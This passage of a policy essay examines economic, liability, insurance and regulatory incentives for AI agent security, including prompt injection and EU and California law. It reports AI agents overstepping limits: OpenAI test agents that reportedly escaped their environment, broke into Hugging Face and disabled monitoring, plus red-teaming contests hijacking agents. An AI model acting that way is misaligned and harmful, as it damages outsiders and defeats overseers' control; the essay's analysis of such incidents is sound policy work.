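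OpenAI, too, offered Lockdown Mode to organizations almost four months before individuals could get it. Both companies evidently think businesses want more control than consumers do, or are more likely to complain without it.

Anthropic gave Enterprise customers notice and a veto, but it isn't obvious that this made them safer. If auto mode really catches far more dangerous commands than people do, the delay left those customers with the weaker protection for longer. Still, an administrator may reasonably want to check that claim first, and an unexpected change could violate a company's internal rules.

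Some businesses switched to auto mode early because of security. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks altogether. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose to name these customers, and they wanted a control that also saved time, so their choices don't show how many businesses would accept a slower agent for better security.

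Consumers are generally less able than business customers to see and reward security. They have no administrator to read a system card and no contract to negotiate. Switching products may not help much, since rival products often run on the same model and share its susceptibility to prompt injection. The products would still differ in isolation, but consumers are least able to inspect that.

### A letter, some bans and controls built in-house

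The best-known complaint from a large customer is *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), by the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, the biggest American bank. Opet wrote that fierce competition had led software providers to put new features ahead of security. He asked for products that are secure by default and for continuous evidence that their controls work, arguing that annual compliance checks were not enough.

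Opet's letter covers online business software in general, but one of his examples is close to an agent. An AI service that organizes calendars connects directly to a company's email with a "read only" role. The service may save time, but anyone who compromises it can read confidential messages. Opet also warns that the growth of AI agents amplifies these risks.

The letter supports the premise that competition hurts security, but only as the opinion of an experienced customer who had reason to put pressure on suppliers. He doesn't compare more and less competitive markets. He also says that customers often have little choice but to rely on a few leading providers, which is a complaint about too little competition. Both claims can be true if providers compete hard for new customers and existing ones can't easily leave.

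JPMorganChase is large enough to demand almost anything in a contract, so its open letter suggests that private demands hadn't been enough. In the letter, Opet urged other companies to reject unsafe integrations until something better was available. There is no good evidence that the letter changed an agent product.

Some companies rejected OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report that Jason Grad, who runs a technology startup, told his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware. A Meta executive told his team they could lose their jobs for running it on their work laptops. The OECD incident monitor's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) describes this as a ban by Meta, but its summary is AI-generated, and the executive's warning covered only his own team.

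The bans may have helped rivals that soon advertised safer versions of the same idea, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw. OpenClaw itself added automatic screening of skills, but researchers had already found hundreds of malicious ones, and that discovery alone could explain the change.

Banks have mostly responded by building controls themselves. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that several did so after experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems. The banks separated their internal agents from critical systems, restricted credentials, kept passwords out of the agents' reach and limited how long an agent may run. The account relies on unnamed sources, but these are the kinds of isolation one would want. One source said the episode discouraged banks from adopting the newest models, which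 hurts the developers.

According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*, the Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Goldman Sachs restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity as well as risk.

All this shows that large customers will spend money on security. But a bank's own sandbox protects only the bank. If the most knowledgeable customers solve the problem privately, platforms face less pressure from the customers most likely to demand a better default, and the small firm with the invoice assistant gets no added protection.

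Customers can also write security requirements into tenders. VentureBeat suggests requiring vendors to test against an attacker who adapts to the model, and to have someone outside the company try to break it. It also advises buyers to run their own attacks before deploying an agent. The advice is sensible, but very small firms won't follow it, and it isn't evidence that other buyers do.

### What people would pay

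PYMNTS surveyed chief financial officers at firms that were using or testing agents. Forty-three percent would give an agent moderate access to their systems with human approval, and none would give it full access. These customers say they want limits, but the survey didn't measure what they would pay for them. People who ask for approval prompts may also click through them later, as Claude Code's users have shown.

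Researchers have measured willingness to pay for security in connected devices, such as cameras and smart televisions. In a 2020 study, *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues had people choose between hypothetical devices that differed in price, features and security label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They were generally willing to pay the most for premium features, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security.

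The result suggests that buyers seem indifferent to security partly because they can't see it, which is probably true for agents too. The amounts are much less likely to carry over, because nobody in the experiment spent their own money, and showing people a security label makes them think about security more than they would in a shop. Unlike a more secure camera, a more secure agent may also be less useful. It may refuse to pay a supplier who has changed banks, for example, and customers can't judge from a label how annoying such refusals will be.

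For agents, a better experiment would offer real customers the same agent with and without a security control, explain what the control prevents and disables, and vary the price. Platforms could run this easily. If most users refused the control even at a low price, that would be strong evidence that they don't want it.

### Certificates and scores

Akerlof listed several institutions that help buyers trust a seller, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. A certificate helps in a similar way, because an expert inspects the product once on behalf of all customers. In the example of the two invoice assistants, isolation saves $1 more per customer a month than it costs, so a reliable certificate costing less than that would be enough to keep the isolated agent on the market.

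Most of the compliance standards that agent companies advertise don't show customers whether an agent is secure. Common ones, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern how a company manages security and protects data. They help customers judge whether a vendor is careless with its own systems, but a company can meet them and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email. Of the 30 products in the index, 25 listed at least one such standard, and 25 published no internal safety results.

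A certificate can attract untrustworthy sellers. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Sites that most need to reassure visitors have the most reason to buy a certificate, and a certifier paid by the sites has little reason to refuse them. An insurer that had to pay for security failures would have more reason to require a strict test.

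Customers would learn more from comparable scores than from a pass or fail. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so none would have earned a certificate that required a perfect record. But some models failed far more often than others, and the more capable ones weren't always safer, so customers can't use general ability as a substitute for a security score.

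The contest also helps interpret Anthropic's comparison. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. If Opus 4.7 was already more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 would probably work on OpenAI's model and mostly fail on better Claude models. The ranking may well be right, but the zero is weak evidence of how the new models would withstand attacks developed against them.

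Any score that matters to sales gives developers a reason to prepare for the test. A developer could train its model to resist 72 known attack scenarios and leave it just as vulnerable to a new one. A score also needs to include how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, as the tests of CaMeL showed.

Keeping some of the attacks secret helps with the first problem. In its pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had seen. However, once a developer learns from withheld attacks, they are no longer secret, so testers have to keep writing new ones. CAISI argues for constantly changing evaluations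 for the same reason.

A score also applies only to a particular product and version. Anthropic's 0.5 percent figure for browser attacks is for Claude in Chrome and Cowork, with all their safeguards. A company that builds an agent on the same model through Anthropic's programming interface doesn't get those safeguards, so it would mislead its customers by quoting the figure. Even an accurate score may be wrong after the next update, which is a good reason to prefer continuous evidence, as Opet does.

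Public money can make this testing less dependent on the companies being tested. Gray Swan, which hosted the contest CAISI describes, named Britain's AI Security Institute as the main sponsor of another of its competitions, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the co-sponsors. The prizes totaled $171,800, a tiny sum for companies of that size. But contests like these mainly test how easily the model can be fooled. The sandbox grades available so far come mostly from reading vendors' documentation, so customers have no independent test of whether a fooled agent could still reach the bank login.

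## Liability and insurance

Customers can't reward a platform for a good agent sandbox if they can't inspect it. Liability can still give the platform a reason to improve its controls if it has to pay for the harm that weak ones allow. It can also protect people who aren't customers. How well liability works depends mainly on how much of the loss the platform bears.

### Who pays under each rule

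Under negligence, a firm pays for harm if it took too little care and this caused the harm. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Product liability is close to strict liability for makers of defective goods, because the injured person generally has to prove a defect but not carelessness. (American courts often judge a product's design by something much closer to negligence.)

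In a contractual disclaimer, the customer agrees that the seller will pay little or nothing for losses. Suppose the invoice assistant costs $30 a month and its terms cap the seller's liability at one year's fees, as is common for software. If a forged invoice costs the customer $50,000, the seller owes at most $360. A disclaimer doesn't normally bind outsiders, since they never agreed to it.

Economists usually advise that whoever could have prevented a loss most cheaply should bear it. With AI agents, that party varies from harm to harm.

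| Harm | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the sandbox sends a user's files to an attacker | The platform | One repair protects every customer |
| The assistant uses a director's login it found in the shared drive | The deployer | It can move the login |
| A malicious skill steals passwords | The extension market | It can check the skill once for everyone |
| A forged invoice names a thief's account | The platform and the deployer | One builds the provenance rule, the other keeps the supplier register accurate |
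| An agent breaks into another company during a test | The developer running the test | Outsiders don't know about the test |

Deployers would have less reason to move their passwords if the platform paid for all losses, and the platform would have less reason to repair its sandbox if deployers paid for them.

### How much of the loss a firm must bear

Suppose a control costs a firm $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected yearly loss falls from $50,000 to $10,000. The control is worth having because this $40,000 reduction is more than it costs.

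A firm that bears only a share *s* of the loss saves only that share of the $40,000. It will pay for the control if

*s* × 40,000 ≥ 30,000, or *s* ≥ 75 percent

A firm that bears half the loss would save only $20,000 from a control that costs $30,000, so it turns the control down, although the firm and the potential victims would together be $10,000 better off with it. If the same control cost $8,000, bearing 20 percent of the loss would be enough for the firm to recover that cost. Partial liability can therefore lead firms to adopt cheap controls but reject expensive ones that are still worth their cost.

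A negligence rule can lower the threshold. If a court would find a firm negligent only when it lacks the control, buying the control removes all of the firm's liability, not just its liability for the losses the control prevents. The threshold then falls to 30,000/50,000, or 60 percent. But the court has to judge correctly what the control costs and how well it works, and victims bear the remaining $10,000 of expected loss.

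Dividing a loss between two firms can leave both with too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a $30,000 security control would prevent $40,000 in losses that a platform and its customer would share equally. Neither will pay for the control alone, because each would save only $20,000. They could split the cost and each come out $5,000 ahead, but the customer would need to know that the platform had installed the control. Outsiders can't make such a bargain because they don't know in advance that they will be victims.

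Competition can raise the threshold above 100 percent. If the control drove away customers worth $15,000 a year in profit, its total cost to the firm would be $45,000, and even a firm that bore every loss would refuse it. But the rivals those customers would choose are also liable. A rival without the control would have to cover larger losses, probably by charging more, so it would win fewer customers.

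*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It expects agents to keep getting cheaper while people's capacity to check their work remains scarce. Firms then have a private reason to deploy unchecked agents, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. In the example, a firm that bears half the loss saves $30,000 by leaving the control out and takes on only $20,000 of extra expected loss. The paper calls for liability rules that make firms bear rare but very large losses too. Its argument is weaker for controls such as sandboxes, which can limit the damage without anyone checking each action.

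### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 law on defective products, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states had until December 9 to bring their laws into line, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the other products it is likely to connect to, and any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by an update or by its failure to supply one needed for safety.

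Several of these rules would make it harder for a platform to avoid paying after a prompt injection. The maker can't exclude liability by contract, and its liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. It can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that would be hard to argue for prompt injection, which OpenAI has said is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

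A platform could still argue that the injured user was partly at fault, and a court that agrees may reduce the compensation. Someone who approved a dangerous command might therefore receive less, even though most testers in Anthropic's study did the same. Courts could reasonably ask whether the approval prompt gave the user a fair chance to notice the danger.

The directive covers few of the harms agents are likely to cause. Only natural persons can claim, so the small firm with the invoice assistant can't. The directive compensates for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for work. Someone would have a good claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but probably not if it leaked them, because a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data. A payment to a thief doesn't easily fit the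 list either, even if the victim is a consumer.

Data theft and fraudulent payment, the two attacks that worry security researchers most, therefore fall largely outside the new rules. The directive will probably not make platforms liable for prompt injection in general, though victims may still have claims under data protection law, contract or national negligence rules.

### California's AB 316 and the American cases

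California took a narrower approach with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. The law, codified as Civil Code section 1714.46, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so neither platforms nor deployers can use that defense.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban in AB 316 as "narrow but targeted". The bill removes one way for a firm to escape liability, but doesn't make it liable without fault. Defendants can still dispute the cause, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. A victim who sues for negligence must also prove the usual elements, which an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature lists as a duty of care, a breach, a sufficiently direct causal link and damage.

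Foreseeability could be the larger obstacle to liability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

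Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts look at how the system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence about the people behind it. The safeguards seem the most useful of the three for agent security. A platform that left out a cheap, well-known control would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the result.

American product liability suits over AI have mostly concerned what chatbots said rather than what agents did. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, treating its chatbot app as a product for claims about the app's design. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026) describes a May 2026 complaint against OpenAI that also combines product liability with claims of psychological harm.

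These cases may help establish that software can be a defective product, but they involve personal injury. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability cases, and leave such losses to contract law. A business that loses money to a forged invoice therefore usually has to rely on its contract, which contains the disclaimer.

The Ninth Circuit's finding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers could also help platforms. They may well cite it to argue that customers are responsible for what their agents do, though it doesn't settle who pays for an accident.

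### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI could not blame a customer, because it had developed the models, chosen the safeguards and was running the test itself. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the break-in is a clear example of harm to an outsider.

*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the agents were part of a test of two models with reduced safety restrictions. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. According to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face found that they had accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. The company was still assessing whether they had exposed partners'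 or customers' data.

Hugging Face also had to investigate the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used an open model on its own systems to work through more than 17,000 actions.

OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing on specialized chips to find out what its agents had done. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) estimates that this cost between $4 million and $15 million, and gives about $7 million as a reasonable guess. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case the effect was mainly to delay research. One of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

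Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (records of what they did) and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defenses. He did not sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* stresses that he wasn't asking for cash. The request was about 14 times Forlini's best guess at the cost of OpenAI's investigation and went well beyond compensation for Hugging Face's own losses.

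OpenAI helped with the forensic investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a program for trusted users. But eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that OpenAI had not agreed to either of Delangue's demands when they became public.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Public officials and an outside group were more willing to take legal action. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in the fall.

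On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission. LASST also accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which turns the economists' externality argument into a legal claim about unfair competition.

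LASST first has to show that the incident harmed it. Hugging Face isn't part of the case, so the group relies on the staff time and money it spent educating regulators and the public, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* and The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* explain. If the court doesn't accept this as harm, the case could end without a decision on whether OpenAI was responsible for its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

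California's own lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community or a large number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models. His claim bears directly on foreseeability, one of the defenses AB 316 leaves open.

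The civil penalties look small beside OpenAI's other costs. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If 80 cases counted as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the investigation. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

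The other remedies California seeks could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments. OpenAI replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

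### Liability or reputation?

OpenAI had spent the 3 million hours and slowed its research by early August, almost two months before LASST sued, so court orders can't explain this first response, though fear of lawsuits might. Forlini gives two reasons for the spending: breaking into a company's computers is a serious crime when a person does it, and OpenAI was preparing to go public, so doubts about its conduct could lower the share price.

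These two motives are hard to separate, and a firm would want to know what its agents had done even without them. Reputation probably mattered more than liability at first, because the most obvious plaintiff had chosen not to sue, while the publicity was immediate and a video of OpenAI's account spread widely.

But reputation probably works less well for ordinary agent failures. An attack by hundreds of agents on a well-known company attracts reporters, whereas a small firm that pays one forged invoice may tell only its bank. Even if the firm complains publicly, other customers can't easily tell whether the platform, the firm or the supplier was at fault.

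Neither pressure prevented the incident. OpenAI had money, lawyers and a reputation to protect before July, yet Delangue suggested to Forlini that it lacked constant monitoring of agent logs, which he said sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, either the company underestimated the danger or the expected cost of an incident was too low to change its behavior. The outages and leaks at other large firms suggest that inexperience was at least part of the reason.

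### When the loss never reaches the firm

A victim may never sue, may lose in court, or may win against a firm that can't pay. Each possibility lowers the share of the loss a firm expects to bear. If firms are held liable in 60 percent of cases and can pay 80 percent of what they owe, the expected share is 48 percent, below the 75 percent needed in the earlier example.

The cause of a harm is hard to prove because the platform usually holds the records. The European directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A platform that keeps few logs may have little to disclose, but a court can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Records of where an agent's data came from would make these disputes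 much easier to settle, but a platform that expects to lose may prefer not to keep them.

Liability deters small firms less, because a startup with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however large the harm. A $30,000 control that cuts the chance of a million-dollar loss by four percentage points saves the startup only $8,000, so the startup won't buy it. Liability could therefore give careless small firms an advantage over large ones that have more to lose. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, which would help the victims but wouldn't make the next startup more careful. Requiring firms to carry insurance could help victims and make firms more careful, if insurers charged careless firms more.

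Open-source publishers may have no assets. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably covers many of the skills on ClawHub. But a company that builds free code into a product it sells is liable if that code makes the product defective. It seems sensible for the seller to bear the loss, because it earns money from the product and can check the code or leave it out. This rule doesn't help someone who installs a free agent and free skills directly, because there is no seller.

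The concern that liability discourages disclosure is harder to answer. OpenAI published technical reports after the July incident, and California used the company's findings against it in court. Lawyers might now advise other companies to publish less. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents had disabled monitoring and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

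Bonta also complains that OpenAI has not been open enough, so silence carries a legal risk too. Courts and legislators could increase that risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident. They could also limit how plaintiffs can use reports that a company files promptly, though victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

### What happened when card fraud changed hands

The history of cash machines suggests that banks take more care when they have to pay for disputed withdrawals. A later change in American card payments shows that shifting liability can lead firms to adopt a particular control.

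Criminals used to counterfeit payment cards by copying their magnetic stripes. Chips are much harder to copy, but shops had to pay for new terminals to read them, while the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from counterfeits. In October 2015, the major card networks changed this for most shops. If someone used a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop generally bore the loss.

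Many shops installed the terminals, and counterfeit fraud in shops fell sharply. Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, so the new rule wasn't the only cause. Fraud also moved to online purchases, where the chip doesn't help. Gas stations got until 2021 to replace the readers in their pumps, partly because the work was expensive. The delay fits the loss-share example, since a costly control needs a stronger incentive.

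Agent security lacks some of the conditions that made this change manageable. Card networks could see whether a terminal had read a chip, and they had contracts with the banks on both sides of a payment. No comparable network connects agent platforms, deployers and the outsiders they may harm. Whether an agent uses a sandbox is also a much less precise test than whether a terminal reads the chip, as the gap between Claude Code's shell commands and its file tools showed.

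The closest equivalent might be a rule for a single type of action, such as payments. If an agent sends money to a new account without checking it against a register, the platform could bear the loss, unless it offered that check and the deployer switched it off, in which case the deployer could bear it. Both sides would know in advance that liability depends on the check, and the payment log would show whether it had run.

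### How insurers could price controls

An insurer can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium that a firm notices before anything goes wrong. In the loss-share example, the expected loss is $50,000 without the control and $10,000 with it. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, installing the control would lower a firm's premium by $40,000, which is more than the control costs.

The discount depends on the insurer knowing which firms have the control. If half of them have it and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone about $30,000. A firm then can't lower its premium by spending on security. Used-car buyers have the same problem, but an insurer has money at stake and can afford an expert. In the example, the control would still be worth its total cost if an inspection cost less than $10,000 a year.

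Insurance can also make firms less careful, because a firm with full cover and a fixed premium bears none of the loss, so insurers usually leave part of each loss with the customer. But if premiums didn't reflect the control, the firm in the example would buy it only if the policy left the firm with at least $750,000 of a $1,000,000 loss, and few firms would want such a policy.

Liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes. If the law doesn't make a platform pay for an outsider's loss, its insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. Insurance can therefore strengthen liability but not replace it.

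Insurers can learn from past claims which controls work, but only if they have enough claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar firms, and half use a control that cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. It would expect about 25 losses a year among the firms without the control and 5 among the firms with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. With 50 firms, it would expect only one or two losses in total, too few to tell whether the control works. Agent products also change every few months, so even a large insurer may be setting prices based on claims from outdated versions.

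Cyber insurers' checks can also be weak. Insurers commonly ask applicants about controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack, claiming that the company had overstated how widely it used this protection. Travelers had asked about the control but discovered the alleged gap only after the attack.

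Insurers may also hesitate to cover agents because many losses could happen at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If they all depend on one model and a single flaw exposes everyone, the insurer could instead face a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion in one year. The average is the same, but the second case could bankrupt the insurer. This concern is realistic because nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index ran on models from three developers. Catalini and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI to check AI, since both systems may miss the same errors.

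In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Firms whose policies include such a clause have to turn to specialized AI cover or their cyber insurance. But Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) questions whether insurers will treat an intrusion by an AI model as a traditional cyber event. The law firm expects legal responsibility to remain with the organizations that develop, deploy or control the AI, so those organizations would have to pay for any losses their insurance didn't cover.

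An insurance exclusion can encourage security, because an uninsured firm that can afford the loss must pay for all of it. The incentive is much weaker for a startup with few assets, and its victims are left with nobody who can pay them. Insurers could offer cover on the condition that an agent has specific limits, such as a payment cap set at the bank or credentials stored where the agent can't read them. They would have to test those limits, because neither past claims nor vendors' documentation can reliably show whether a tricked agent could reach the bank login. A small firm can't justify paying for such a test, but an insurer could use one result to price thousands of policies.

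## Regulation and standards

A regulator can require a payment cap from every seller, while an insurer can require one only from sellers that want its insurance. A regulator can also keep a product off the market, even if its maker has too few assets to fear a lawsuit.

Governments and industry bodies have four main instruments, which answer different premises of the argument that competition makes firms invest too little in security.

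| Instrument | What it does | Premise it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum security duty | Requires a control in every product | Losses fall on others; early market share lasts, so firms rush |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Makes firms reveal flaws and attacks | Buyers can't judge the controls |
| Audit | Has an outsider check a firm's claims | Buyers can't judge the controls |
| Voluntary standard | Describes good practice | Controls are costly, and a shared design makes them cheaper to build |

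No instrument gives back the function that a control takes away. A minimum duty only ensures that a firm's rivals lose it too.

A rule can apply to the wrong part of an agent. A requirement to test the language model might make an invoice assistant harder to fool, but it would not change where the platform stores the assistant's bank login. To limit the damage a fooled agent can do, a rule has to cover the product's permissions, isolation or data provenance.

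### Europe's security minimum

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets conditions for selling connected hardware and software in Europe, is the closest thing to a minimum security requirement for agent products. As of December 2026, only its reporting duties bind manufacturers. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

Several of the requirements in the official text, published by the European Union (2024), could reach an agent's controls.

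| Requirement | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Secure settings by default | Bypass mode and open network access start switched off |
| Protection from unauthorized access | The platform guards stored logins |
| Processing only the data the product needs | The invoice assistant can't read the payroll |
| Limited attack surfaces | Fewer connectors are active at the start |
| Protection of commands and data from changes the user hasn't authorized | Possibly, some defense against prompt injection |

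The list covers permissions and isolation fairly well but doesn't explicitly require provenance. The last row might cover it indirectly, but an injected email changes what the agent does without altering any stored command, so a regulator may decide that row doesn't apply.

The wording gives platforms a lot of discretion. Each requirement applies "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. A secure default also doesn't stop users from changing the setting, so a platform could probably keep bypass mode as an option.

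Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Read literally, this could ban every agent that handles email from strangers, since prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can fully remove. Regulators will more likely apply it to specific flaws with a known fix, such as the one that let a hook run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder.

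The act is stricter with some of the software around an agent. It classes browsers, password managers and operating systems as "important" products, and puts hypervisors and container software in a higher class that generally needs an outside assessment. An AI browser such as Comet would probably count as a browser. A coding agent isn't on the list, so its maker could usually do its own assessment, even if the sandbox underneath needed an outside one.

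### Which agents the act covers

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a piece of software depends partly on how the customer gets it. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the act covers a program the user runs locally, but not one the user only reaches through a browser. The maker's own servers count as part of a local program if the program needs them for one of its functions. Software that a company's staff write for internal use is also outside the act, according to Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?*.

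For the small firm with the invoice assistant, this gives four different answers:

| How the firm gets the assistant | Does the act cover it? |
|---|---|
| It buys a program and installs it | Yes |
| It logs in to a website | Generally not |
| It installs free software that nobody makes money from | No |
| Its own staff build it | No |

All four versions could read the same inbox and pay from the same account. A seller could therefore avoid the rules by moving its assistant to a website, although other European data protection and cloud security laws might still apply. A model that the seller rents from another company probably falls outside the act too, because the seller didn't develop it.

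OpenClaw would fall outside the EU Cyber Resilience Act as long as nobody earns money from it. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) adds that voluntary donations don't usually change this, but charging a price does. The exemption spares volunteers paperwork they lack the resources to handle, but it would also apply to OpenClaw, whose extension market has had some of the worst security failures so far.

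### Reporting an attack within a day

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report when attackers exploit a vulnerability in their product and when a severe incident affects its security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

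Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report the flaw in Claude Cowork's allowlist only if someone had used it in a real attack. If that had happened after September 11, Anthropic would have had one day to report it after becoming aware of the attack.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the time limit for reporting an attack starts when the manufacturer becomes "aware" of it. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that this means being reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that an attack is taking place. A platform that keeps few logs will reach that certainty less often than one that monitors its agents closely, so the reporting duty could discourage monitoring. From December 2027 the act will also require products to record relevant activity, but users will be able to opt out.

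The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users. This helps existing customers protect themselves, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two assistants, who can't look up how many attacks each has suffered.

### Laws that stop at the model

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. They may lead a developer to train its model to resist prompt injection, but they don't require an agent platform to prevent the agent from accessing a customer's bank login.

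The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems come closer. They include protection against attacks and effective human oversight, and the law specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That could apply to approval prompts that users click through. But lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The invoice assistant probably wouldn't qualify even then, since the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not paying bills.

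American state laws on frontier AI focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both address harms such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so a forged invoice for $50,000 falls far below the threshold. The laws may improve a developer's general security practices, but they set no defaults for an agent's permissions, sandbox or records of where data came from.

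### The Federal Trade Commission's general power

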